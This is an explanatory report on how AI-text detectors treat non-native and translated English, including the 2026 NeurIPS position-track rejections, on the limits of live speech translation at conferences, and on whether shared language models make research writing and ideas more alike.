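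Neither forum seems to have changed its rules since August 2026. Someone who can read English but not write it will probably have an easier time on the EA Forum, because a good translated post can reach the front page there, even if it carries a label.

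## AI-text detectors and writers who translate or polish their English

LessWrong rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, the EA Forum labels them, and one conference track has used a detector to reject 178 papers. A detector could wrongly flag English prose that the author in Recife wrote without help. It could also flag a model's translation of the author's Portuguese essay. That flag would be correct, because a model chose the words, but it would not show who worked out the argument.

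A more accurate detector solves only the first problem. It may make the second worse, because it catches more of the texts whose wording came from a model.

### From predictable words to trained classifiers

Early detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. After "the difference was statistically", for example, "significant" gets a high probability and "delicious" almost none. The detector combines these probabilities into a single number, the perplexity:

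perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of words and p₁ is the probability of the first one. If every word had a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2; at 2%, it would be 50. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine text. Some also measure "burstiness", or how much the writing varies from sentence to sentence. But a small vocabulary also makes a person's writing more predictable, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that low perplexity and low burstiness are common in the English of non-native speakers.

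Newer detectors learn from labelled examples. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) describes how the company Pangram trains the detector that the EA Forum uses. Pangram has models write counterparts to human texts that match them in topic, writing level and tone, so that the detector cannot rely on those features to tell them apart. It then finds the human texts that most resemble machine output and trains on those too. The human examples include casual English from social media, and some of the machine examples come from models prompted to write like a non-native speaker. If this works, simple or clumsy English alone should not trigger a flag.

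AI-text detectors score a long document one window at a time. By default, Pangram's windows contain about 250 to 350 words, according to NeurIPS (2026), and it flags a window if the probability of AI text exceeds 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 60% doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that a model wrote the paper, or that a model wrote 60% of the words. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the mathematics of detection, points out that a reader could interpret "98% AI-generated" in either of these ways.

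### The TOEFL study of 2023

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which Weixin Liang and other Stanford researchers published in the journal Patterns in 2023. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL English test, written by Chinese students according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

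Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), links the errors to perplexity, which was significantly lower in the 18 essays than in the others. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. This suggests that plain vocabulary caused the errors, although the simplified essays also contained some of ChatGPT's wording.

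Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, responded that it had found a significant difference between native and non-native authors only in texts shorter than the 300-word minimum it recommends. If that is right, the bias matters more for a forum comment than for a paper, and the EA Forum has good reason not to label comments.

The 61.3% figure is a poor guide to current detectors. It averages the results of seven tools from 2023, not including Pangram, on essays from a single exam.

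### Newer tests on human-written English

Most of the recent figures for non-native writers come from companies that sell detectors. Emi reports that Pangram flagged eight of 25,021 texts by learners of English (0.032%) and none of the 91 TOEFL essays. That rate is about three times the company's 0.01% figure for text in general, but both are tiny. According to the same post, GPTZero reports a 1.1% error rate on the TOEFL essays, and Turnitin's rates for texts over 300 words are 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers. Copyleaks claims a rate below 1% in *AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content*.

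Independent tests support Pangram's general claims. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that it was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the newer Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out. Both tools rarely labeled these essays "AI", but Pangram's error rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as a flag. People who polish their English with a model are the most likely to get a "mixed" label, so a low error rate for "AI" doesn't show that the EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label is reliable.

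*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tests 13 freely available detectors on writing that is closer to second-language research papers than web pages or admissions essays are. The dataset contains 135,389 documents that non-native speakers sent to the editing service Wordvice, about half of them academic manuscripts, along with the versions its human editors corrected. In the documents from before ChatGPT, where every flag should be an error, individual detectors flagged anywhere from 0.0% to 100.0% of the unedited originals. The four that rely on simple word statistics flagged almost everything.

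Part of this range comes from how the researchers set up the test. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the cut-off at 0.5, whether or not that suited the detector. They also had no texts by native speakers for comparison, and a cut-off that flags 99.8% of non-native manuscripts would probably flag most native ones too. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) describes a similar problem in Kazakh. Detectors trained on English flagged honest writers' work as AI-generated, partly because nobody had set the cut-offs using local human writing.

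The effect of the human editing is more informative, because the study compares each document before and after it. Of the two detectors Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE, the first flagged 25.2% of documents before editing and 31.6% after, while the second flagged 16.7% before and 7.6% after. Hiring a copyeditor may therefore raise or lower an author's risk of a false accusation, depending on which detector someone else chooses. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice. The study includes no commercial detectors, so it can't confirm or refute Pangram's figures.

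### Correct flags on polished and translated texts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, gave Pangram and GPTZero 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. When they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract, Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewrites and GPTZero 37.6%. For 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after rewriting were 80.1% and 48.5%, although some of their authors may already have used a model.

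Karr and colleagues treat these rewrites as a stand-in for light editing that a university might permit. But their prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, which is redrafting rather than light editing. The detectors correctly flagged a model's work on the wording, but they could not detect that the findings still belonged to the original researchers.

The rates also depended on the subject. Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 69.9% of the rewrites in computer science and 92.4% in theology. Scores tended to be higher for text with long words and academic vocabulary, and lower for text with numbers and symbols. A detector may therefore score a conceptual alignment essay more like a theology abstract than a computer science one.

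Asking a model only to fix grammar seems less risky with current detectors. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors often flagged human writing after very slight polishing. But when the NeurIPS organisers asked a model only to correct errors or lightly polish the sentences, Pangram flagged none of the results. They used ten passages of 100 words each, so the true rate of flagging could still be substantial.

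Translation has received less attention, and Karr and colleagues did not test it. Translate Book's *Translating with AI Does Not Trigger AI Detectors* reports that Pangram scored 495 of 500 samples from AI translations of 100 books as human-written. Translate Book sells AI book translations, so it has an interest in this result. It also tried only a few models and ran the full test on only one detector. Slator's *New Benchmark Tests AI Detection Across Languages and Translation* reports that research on the BLUFF benchmark found AI-translated and jointly edited texts harder to classify than purely human or purely generated ones.

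If the book result also holds for essays, detectors will flag close translations less often than redrafts, even though the author wrote some of the English in a redraft and none in a translation. This may be because a translating model has to follow the author's sentences, which leaves less room for its usual phrasing. Authors can't rely on this difference, however, because a vendor could train its next detector on translations.

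### The NeurIPS position paper track

Researchers who write conceptual alignment papers now need peer review before arXiv will post their work. They can try the position paper track at NeurIPS, whose 2026 rules on AI use were stricter than the main conference's. A paper had to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. Authors also had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule.

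The organisers ran Pangram on 969 submissions, and 273 of them (28.2%) scored 100%. They had not expected so many, since Pangram had classed only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. They therefore compared the scores with those at other venues. None of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT was released, reached 50%. In the position paper track, 8.2% of the 2025 submissions had scored 100%.

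The organisers next examined window size. If a model wrote 100 words of a 300-word passage, that might be enough to flag the whole passage when it is treated as a single window, and all 300 words would count towards the paper's AI score. If the passage is split into three 100-word windows, only one might be flagged, and only a third of the passage would count. When the organisers switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%, and the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

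With smaller windows, the detector also misses more machine text. The organisers had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows. The organisers chose 100-word windows, accepting some missed machine text to reduce the risk of overstating how much AI an author had used.

In the last check, the organisers had GPT-5.5 proofread, restructure, translate or replace ten passages from FAccT 2022 papers. They report that Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses but did flag the clearly forbidden ones, such as generating a passage from a one-sentence plan. It also never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less. The organisers classed translation as "borderline permissible", along with heavy copy-editing and restructuring, because it keeps the meaning but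 may replace most of the wording.

They combined the scores with other information to decide what to do with each paper.

| Outcome | Pangram score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejected without appeal | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
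| Rejected without appeal | At least 50% | The authors said they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | From 80% to below 90% | None | 123 |

In total, the track rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and requested evidence for another 123 (12.7%) by 15 June. Their authors had to share a version history that showed the paper before and after the main AI edits, and to show that the edits had added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many of these 123 papers it went on to reject.

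The organisers say they are so strict partly because letting AI write an argumentative paper has little benefit for the research community. They also argue that generated text often reads smoothly but doesn't mean what its authors intended, leaving reviewers to check it. The organisers accept that an author might verify every line and use a model only to rephrase their own ideas. But readers can't tell from the text whether this happened, and with so many papers apparently in breach, the organisers did not want to rely on authors' word.

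This is close to LessWrong's argument from testimony, and it is reasonable for a venue that has to assign reviewers to nearly a thousand papers. Its weakness is that the organisers had an appeal procedure that could identify a responsible author, but denied it to the papers with the highest scores. If a detector flags a translated paper, the score could easily be that high, because the model has worded every window of text.

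### How many flags were wrong

If people had written all 969 papers without AI, the detector would wrongly flag about one paper at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 48 at a rate of 5%. The organisers cite 0.1% as the upper limit from audits of Pangram.

False positives at either rate would account for only a small share of the 301 papers that the organisers acted on. Explaining all 301 this way would take a rate of about 31%, so most of the flags must have been right about the wording. The rate still matters to people who were wrongly flagged. If it was 5% and the detector caught every machine-written paper, about 35 of the 301 would have been human-written. At 0.1%, there would probably have been one or none.

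PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that a Reddit user, Asleep-Requirement13, whose paper the track had rejected, objected that the detector was "uncalibrated". The organisers had not measured its error rate on the 2026 submissions, because nobody knew for certain how those papers had been written. The user also ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%, but acknowledged that this doesn't prove AI authorship. All these scores are below 80%, so the chairs' papers would have been rejected only if they had failed to declare any AI use. But if people wrote those papers without AI, a score in that range is weak evidence that anyone used it, and the track rejected 22 papers partly on scores that could have been as low as 50%.

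The FAccT papers are the organisers' best evidence. Finding no errors in 159 papers is also consistent with a true error rate of nearly 2%, and 2% of 969 is about 19 papers. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports a larger test by the vendor, with no false positives on any available ICLR or NeurIPS paper from before 2022, although some of those papers were in Pangram's training data. The true rate in the position paper track was therefore probably well below 5%.

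Old papers can't settle the question, though. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that models subtly influence how their users write, which blurs the line between human and machine writing that detectors are supposed to find. A researcher who has learned much of their academic English from a chatbot since 2023 may now write like one even without its help. The controls also give no separate figure for non-native speakers, so a low overall rate could hide a higher one for them. A paper's windows aren't independent evidence either, because they usually share an author. If the detector misjudges that author's style in one window, it may do so in all of them.

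Requarth makes a similar complaint in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* about the newsletter platform Substack, which has also adopted Pangram. Outside tests match Pangram's claims, but Requarth knows of no plan to estimate how often the tool is wrong in actual use. NeurIPS could have made such an estimate by asking a random sample of authors for their version histories, regardless of their scores. Other conferences have relied less on detectors. At ICLR a high score only led to a closer look, and ICML checked its reviewers without generic detectors, as Agarwal and colleagues report.

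### When the wording is a model's and the ideas are not

Even a detector that never makes a mistake can lead a conference to reject the wrong papers. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, shows this with a simple model of three kinds of author:

- Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing themselves.
- Type B authors leave much of the thinking and the writing to AI.
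- Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write everything.

The author in Recife is close to type C, although someone who has written a full essay in Portuguese determines much more of a model's output than someone who only writes a prompt.

Hullman supposes that 40% of submissions come from type A, 40% from type B and 20% from type C. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups and leaves type A alone. The chance that a flagged paper comes from type B is then

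0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 2/3.

Whether a flag justifies rejection depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, the conference should reject flagged papers only if the chance that a flagged paper is unacceptable exceeds two thirds. In Hullman's example, the chance is exactly two thirds. If type C rises to 25% of submissions and type A falls by the same amount, the chance drops to about 62%, and a flag alone does not justify rejection.

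Hullman stresses that the percentages are invented. A venue with many non-native authors probably has more papers of type C. If types B and C were equally common, half the flagged papers would contain their authors' own ideas, and no improvement in the detector would change that.

Hullman still doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as wading through questionable generated papers does. That may be true for a large conference, but a smaller venue, such as a safety workshop, should be able to ask every flagged author for an earlier draft before rejecting anything. The author in Recife could send the Portuguese essay the same day, while someone who generated the whole paper would struggle to produce a draft.

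## Live translation of talks, meetings and conversations

If a workshop accepts the paper from Recife, its author will have to present it and answer questions. A live translation reaches the audience within seconds, so there is no time to correct mistakes as there is with a written translation. Live translation software is now good enough to be useful for prepared talks, but in a fast discussion the delay causes more trouble than the mistakes.

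### From sound to captions

Live translation software recognises speech, translates it, and then displays captions or reads the translation out in a synthetic voice. Many systems use a separate program for each step. Others use one model that translates speech directly into text or speech in another language.

Developers can improve separate programs one at a time and read the transcript to find where a mistake came from. A single model can use information that a transcript loses, such as the speaker's tone. Systems with separate programs did best in the 2025 live translation task of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), according to Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026). Their team in Valencia built its 2026 entry from a small speech recogniser and a version of the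 language model Qwen 3.5 that fits on a consumer graphics card.

The software can't wait for the end of a sentence, so it repeatedly transcribes the latest stretch of sound as more comes in. In an example from Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues, the first attempt is "the ether near Plasencia" and the next is "the weather in Palencia reminds me of Valencia and". A cautious rule releases only the opening words that are the same in both attempts, in this case just "the". A looser rule releases words sooner but makes more mistakes. Iranzo-Sánchez's team allowed small differences between transcripts but used the cautious rule for the translation.

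### Waiting for the verb

Some of the delay comes from grammar, and faster computers can't remove it. For example, the German sentence "Die Entwickler haben das Modell nach dem ersten Täuschungsversuch abgeschaltet" means "The developers shut the model down after the first attempt at deception." English needs the verb right after "the developers", but the German speaker takes another two or three seconds to reach "abgeschaltet" ("shut down"). Until then, the sentence could still end in "veröffentlicht" ("released").

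The software can wait for the verb or guess it. It can also delay the verb in the translation by using a clumsier sentence, such as "The developers, after the first attempt at deception, shut the model down." If it guesses wrong, it can correct a caption, but a synthetic voice will already have said the wrong word. In Japanese, even more of the meaning can come at the end of the sentence, because negation often comes there. "Kono moderu wa hito ni kyōryoku shimasu" means "this model cooperates with people", and changing the last word to "shimasen" makes it "this model doesn't cooperate with people".

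Live captions are tiring to read when the software keeps revising them. *Can AI interpretation increase inclusivity?* (Fair, Medina-Báez and colleagues, 2024) describes a session at the Ecological Society of America's 2024 meeting where researchers spoke Cantonese, Mandarin, Portuguese or Spanish and software produced English captions. When the software reordered sentences from the Asian languages, the text rearranged itself on screen and the audience struggled to follow. Fair and colleagues recommend showing each sentence only once the speaker has finished it. That would fix the problem, but the delay would be as long as the sentence.

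### When the software mishears a term

When separate programs transcribe and translate speech, the translation program receives only the transcript. Suppose a speaker describes "a corrigible model", meaning one that accepts correction, and the recogniser transcribes it as "a courageous model". The translation program will correctly translate this as "ein mutiges Modell", which will confuse German listeners. A single model that does both jobs can also get the word wrong, and it may leave no transcript that would reveal the mistake.

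Accents make such mistakes more likely. *Creating diverse and inclusive scientific practices for research datasets and dissemination* reports that automatic captions of technical English can get as few as 2–3% of words wrong if the speech is clear and the microphone is good. It also reports that recognisers tend to work best with American accents, so a non-native speaker may get worse captions than a native speaker for the same talk. At the ecology session, the software also worked better with Colombian Spanish than with Puerto Rican Spanish.

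The ecologists' software also could only process one language at a time, and it handled English terms poorly in the middle of a Spanish or Mandarin sentence. Speakers had to use terms from their own language, which felt unnatural because they had long used the English ones. Alignment researchers would have the same problem. Someone giving a talk in Portuguese about "reward hacking" might have to invent a Portuguese name for it on the spot.

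One remedy is to tell the recogniser which terms to expect. Macháček and Polák (2025), in *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models*, did this by putting terms from the field in the prompt. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues extracted keywords from the paper behind each talk, which cut the share of wrong words from 7.2% to 6.4%. In a 15-minute talk of about 2,250 words, that would be roughly 144 errors instead of 162. This improvement may matter more than its size suggests if the 18 corrected words are key terms in the talk.

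### Measurements on conference talks

For several years, researchers tested live translation on ACL 60/60, a set of recorded talks from a 2022 computational linguistics conference. According to *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024), the set contains an hour of English speech with translations into ten languages, and it is harder than the TED talks used before because it has non-native speakers, uneven recordings and many technical terms. The system in *CMU’s IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation System* (Ouyang et al., 2025) scored 44.3 BLEU for Chinese with a delay of 2.7 seconds, and 25.1 for German with a delay of 2.3 seconds. BLEU measures how much of the wording matches a human translation. Its scores aren't comparable between languages, so the higher score for Chinese doesn't show that the Chinese translation was better.

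The 2026 figures come from a newer set of scientific talks, *MCIF* (2025), for which people transcribed English presentations and translated them into German, Italian and Chinese. Many of the talks are about language processing, so they are closer to AI safety research than the articles in the 28-language quiz or the texts in WMT's general task. The table shows the Valencia team's own measurements of its entry, including a separate test of Czech-to-English translation. The scores are from XCOMET, a program that rates translation quality, where higher is better.

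| Translation | Average delay | Score | Score with the speaker's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.89 s | 90.26 | 92.05 |
| English to German | 3.41 s | 92.67 | 93.70 |
| English to Italian | 1.89 s | 85.16 | 87.03 |
| English to Italian | 3.36 s | 87.97 | 89.36 |
| English to Chinese | 1.80 s | 78.46 | 82.12 |
| English to Chinese | 3.44 s | 82.79 | 84.56 |
| Czech to English | 1.56 s | 77.60 | not tested |
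| Czech to English | 2.79 s | 82.77 | not tested |

Waiting about a second and a half longer raised the score by two to five points. For the last column, the system had the keywords from the speaker's paper and translated the paper in advance, so it could look up similar sentences during the talk. In Chinese, this helped the fast version almost as much as the longer wait did. Speakers who send the organisers their paper or a list of terms beforehand could therefore get better captions without added delay, if the software can use this material.

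Quality has improved quickly. With a delay of 3.18 seconds, the team's 2025 system scored 86.85 for German, almost six points below the slower version in the table. These scores are automatic, and in text translation automatic scores have sometimes differed from human judgments. When human judges compared live systems in 2025, they clearly preferred the winning system to the Valencia team's, which was faster but less accurate. So for a talk, an extra second or two of delay seems worth accepting for better accuracy.

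Some delays are also much longer than the average. In the slower German version, half of the words had a delay of about three seconds or less, but one in a hundred had a delay of more than six. The faster versions reduce the delay partly by showing provisional text and then rewriting it. In German they deleted about one piece of text for every six in the final translation, and in Chinese more than one for every three.

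Most of these tests show how well an audience can follow a talk translated from English. Verbs come early in English, so the software rarely has to wait for them. The delay could be longer when a researcher addresses an English-speaking audience in German or Japanese, where verbs often come late. Translation in this direction would do the most to reduce a presenter's need for English.

### Two conferences that tried it

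At the ecology session, 27 of 32 respondents said they were likely to attend future sessions with translated captions, and 29 of 30 agreed that the technology makes conferences more inclusive for non-native speakers. These attendees had chosen a session on AI interpretation, so they probably liked the idea already. But they also found that the captions scrolled too fast, even though the speakers had rehearsed pauses, and Fair and colleagues concluded that the technology was not ready for widespread use.

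A much larger trial took place in 2025 at the International Congress for Conservation Biology in Brisbane, which had 1,890 delegates. Tatsuya Amano, who had led the 2021 survey of environmental scientists, led the trial. The organisers used a service called Wordly to transcribe every talk in English and translate it into more than 60 languages. According to the University of Queensland's *UQ-led conference trial breaks down language barriers in science* (2026), delegates used it more than 2,100 times over five days, and four in five users called it extremely or very helpful. That is only about one use per delegate, so many must have gone without it most of the time.

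Non-native speakers also reported significantly less difficulty with preparing presentations and with networking than at earlier conferences. This improvement can't all be attributed to live translation. The Society for Conservation Biology's *The Most Language-Inclusive ICCB in Its History?* also lists free AI editing for abstracts and presentations, mentors for 26 presenters, a guide to speaking clearly, and a promise not to reject abstracts for poor English. Participants also compared the congress with other events from memory, and anyone who stayed away because of their English was not there to answer.

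Only two delegates gave their talks in their own languages, Japanese and Indonesian, while the rest of the room followed the translation. This was a first for the conference. Most of the other presenters may have been comfortable enough in English, or may not have trusted software to translate their main argument. At least one presenter who didn't speak English reported that the software had mistranslated key terms. The service also lacked many languages, including Indigenous languages that some delegates spoke.

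Organisers can now buy live translation without hiring interpreters or installing equipment. ASIS&T's *Live Translation at AM26 with Wordly* describes the service at a 2026 meeting of information scientists. Presenters speak the language they prefer, and attendees use their own phones or laptops to read captions or hear translated audio in the language they choose. EURORDIS's *Interpretation Options* lists more than 60 languages for participants at a 2026 conference on rare diseases, including Afrikaans, Haitian Creole and Lao. Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet can also translate captions, though the available languages vary and may depend on the subscription.

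English captions may be just as useful as live translation to many alignment researchers. Someone who reads English papers every day but loses track of a fast speaker needs a transcript rather than a translation. English captions avoid translation errors and some of the delay, and they leave technical terms such as "reward hacking" unchanged.

### Losing a turn in a discussion

A three-second translation delay hardly matters to someone listening to a 20-minute talk, but it matters more in a discussion, where people usually leave well under a second between speakers.

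Suppose a researcher reads an English discussion in German translation and answers in German, with a delay of 3.4 seconds each way. If the researcher thinks for one second before answering a question, the others wait almost eight seconds after the question to hear the first English words, and somebody else has probably answered by then. With the faster German version, they would still wait almost five seconds. The wait could be longer if the German answer has its verb at the end.

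The people most likely to need translation may also find it hardest to speak up and be heard. *Native languages in the EA community* gives a first-hand account of university classmates whose first language wasn't English being interrupted more often and dismissed sooner, even when others' contributions seemed less insightful. *English as a dominant language in the movement* summarises research finding that non-native speakers avoid giving opinions in meetings for fear of seeming incompetent. Translation that adds a long pause before each answer is unlikely to help with either problem.

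Tone also matters more in conversation. "That's an interesting threat model" can be praise or a polite way of saying that the threat is far-fetched, and a listener who misses the scepticism may respond without addressing the speaker's doubts. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested how well systems convey a speaker's intent, not just the words. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale.

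Changing how the discussion is run is probably easier than removing the delay. A chair can keep a list of speakers, so nobody has to compete for a gap, and can take written questions, which participants can translate and check first. Native speakers can also slow down and use simpler words. One commenter on *Native English speaker EAs could you please speak slower*, who had lived for years in a country with another language, estimated that they understood 95–99% of what people said when those people adapted their speech, and 20–50% when they didn't. This is one person's guess, but adapting speech is free and also works in corridor conversations, where there are no captions.

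### Interpretation at AI safety events

*How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration*, an EA Forum post by Andrew Myerscough, is the field's most direct discussion of live interpreting. Myerscough argues that groups in Spanish-speaking countries, such as those around EA events in Mexico and Colombia, have valuable ideas about AI ethics and reducing risks locally that often don't reach the wider debate. He asks how much language barriers delay the spread of ideas about AI misalignment, whether anyone has measured this, and what could be done cheaply. He suggests an organisation that would provide Spanish–English interpreters trained in AI safety terms.

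The post doesn't seem to have received any replies. It gives no example of an idea that got lost, so it is better read as a proposal than as evidence of the problem's size. In comments elsewhere on the forum, Myerscough writes about setting up such an organisation, with "UN level interpreters" for Spanish, Portuguese and French.

There are no obvious public accounts of AI safety events offering interpretation or translated captions, although some may have done so without announcing it. Nor does anyone seem to have measured whether live translation changes who attends safety events, who presents or who speaks up. Surveys in other fields suggest that there are people it could encourage to take part. In *Bioinformatics in Español*, about 68% of 1,510 participants in Spanish-language bioinformatics events had avoided presenting at scientific events because they felt insecure about their English.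 People who sign up for events in Spanish are probably less confident in English than Spanish-speaking researchers in general, so the share in alignment research could be much lower.

The good ratings from Brisbane may not carry over to safety workshops either, since the service there covered prepared talks, and people often go to a small workshop for the discussion. A safety conference could copy the Brisbane approach for its talks and collect a list of terms from each speaker. Interpreters cost more, but they can ask a speaker to repeat a word and tell the chair that somebody is waiting to answer. If Myerscough's organisation can afford only a few interpreters, they would probably help more in the small discussion groups than in the main hall.

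## Whether shared writing tools make style and ideas more alike

When thousands of researchers edit their papers with the same few models, the whole literature could lose variety, an effect known as homogenization.

Wording, argument structure and ideas can each converge without the others. Wording converges if authors in Recife and Osaka both start writing that results "underscore" something. Structure converges if both open with a gap in the literature, answer two mild objections and end with a call for more research. Ideas converge if both recommend monitoring a model's reasoning when one of them would otherwise have argued for something else. For authors who ask a model only for corrections, the main risk is more uniform wording. A model that redrafts the text can also rearrange the argument, and one that supplies ideas or objections can change what an author concludes.

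### Many authors, a few models

Language models learn to predict text, so they start out more likely to produce common phrases and common answers. Developers then usually train them on people's preferences, which raises the probability of the kinds of answer that most raters like. An answer that a third of the raters love and the rest dislike tends to become less likely. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training is identified as a possible cause of lost variety.

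According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to vary less than ideas from separate people. For example, suppose 40 of 100 researchers would name the same approach as the most promising for a safety problem, while the other 60 would name a dozen alternatives. A model might name the common approach in 80 of 100 chats. Each answer would be sensible, but if each researcher adopted the answer from their own chat, support for the alternatives would fall from 60 people to 20.

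*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) adds that models learn mostly from mainstream work in English. A researcher who relies on a model to search the literature may miss a relevant paper in Portuguese. This is an argument about how models are likely to behave, not a measurement.

### What average similarity measures

Most studies of homogenization compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that Abdulhai and colleagues used to measure shifts in meaning. The similarity of two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

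similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Researchers average it over all pairs of texts (ten texts make 45 pairs). If the average rises, the texts have become more alike.

The average similarity between embeddings doesn't show what has become more alike, because an embedding reflects a text's topic, vocabulary, tone and format as well as its claims. The embeddings of two essays with opposite conclusions could become more similar just because a model rewrote both essays in the same tone.

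Other measures can also fail to separate form from content. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. In the health and life sciences, the variety of topics seemed to fall faster after 2022, as one would expect if language models were narrowing research. But much of the similarity came from standard statements about licences, open data and each author's role, which more and more papers contained. After the researchers removed 105 of these stock terms, the trends looked much more like those in physics and mathematics, where variety had barely changed.

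### Experiments with stories and short essays

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4.

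Raters found the stories 5.4% more novel if the writer could request one idea and 8.1% more novel if the writer could request five. The writers who scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, and with five ideas available they caught up with the highest scorers. But the stories became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The change is small, but the scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

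GPT-4 supplied plots, and participants wrote the stories. An author who already has an argument needs help with the English, not the ideas. According to a review of such research cited in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the loss of variety depends on where in the creative process people use AI. In another story experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime when AI did more of the creative work.

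Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested help with wording by having 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short English texts, three about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and one requesting leave from work. GPT-4o offered 65 of the participants suggestions of up to ten words as they typed.

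The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. The suggestions shifted Indian writers towards the Americans' unaided style more than they shifted Americans towards the Indians'. A classifier identified the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

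Some of the change was in content. Unaided Indian writers described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali or cooking biryani in the Malabar style, while assisted writers mentioned family gatherings and "rich" flavours. But leave requests contain little about food or festivals, so style must have changed too. Corrected grammar can't fully explain the change in style, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

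The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' texts became more alike, but there is no clear evidence that the suggestions narrowed any gap in writing speed.

Only 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions. Each essay appears in many pairs, but the significance tests treat the pairs as independent, which overstates the certainty of the similarity results. People saw the suggestions while they were still deciding what to say, so the suggestions may have had more influence than corrections to a finished draft would.

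### Wording and structure in scientific papers

An author's first language often leaves traces in their English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a classifier to detect these traces in abstracts, then tested it on language-processing papers by eight groups of authors, including Japanese, French, British and American ones. It identified the right group for 72.8% of papers published up to 2015, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 65.0% for papers from 2016 to 2022 and 63.3% for those from 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop, which came before ChatGPT, was statistically significant. Utami and Sasano link it to the spread of neural machine translation from 2016.

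French, German and Italian authors began to use fewer articles such as "the", as East Asian authors already did, so non-native authors did not simply move towards native English. British authors became harder to distinguish from Americans. Chinese authors remained easy to identify, perhaps because many use Chinese models. The samples were small (50 papers per group and period), and Utami and Sasano inferred authors' languages from names and institutions.

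Rewriting the abstracts with language models weakened the traces more than the passage of time had. The classifier's overall score on the most recent abstracts fell from 0.62 to 0.40 after GPT-4o rewrote them. That drop is closer to an upper limit than to the effect of current practice, because many authors use a model selectively or not at all.

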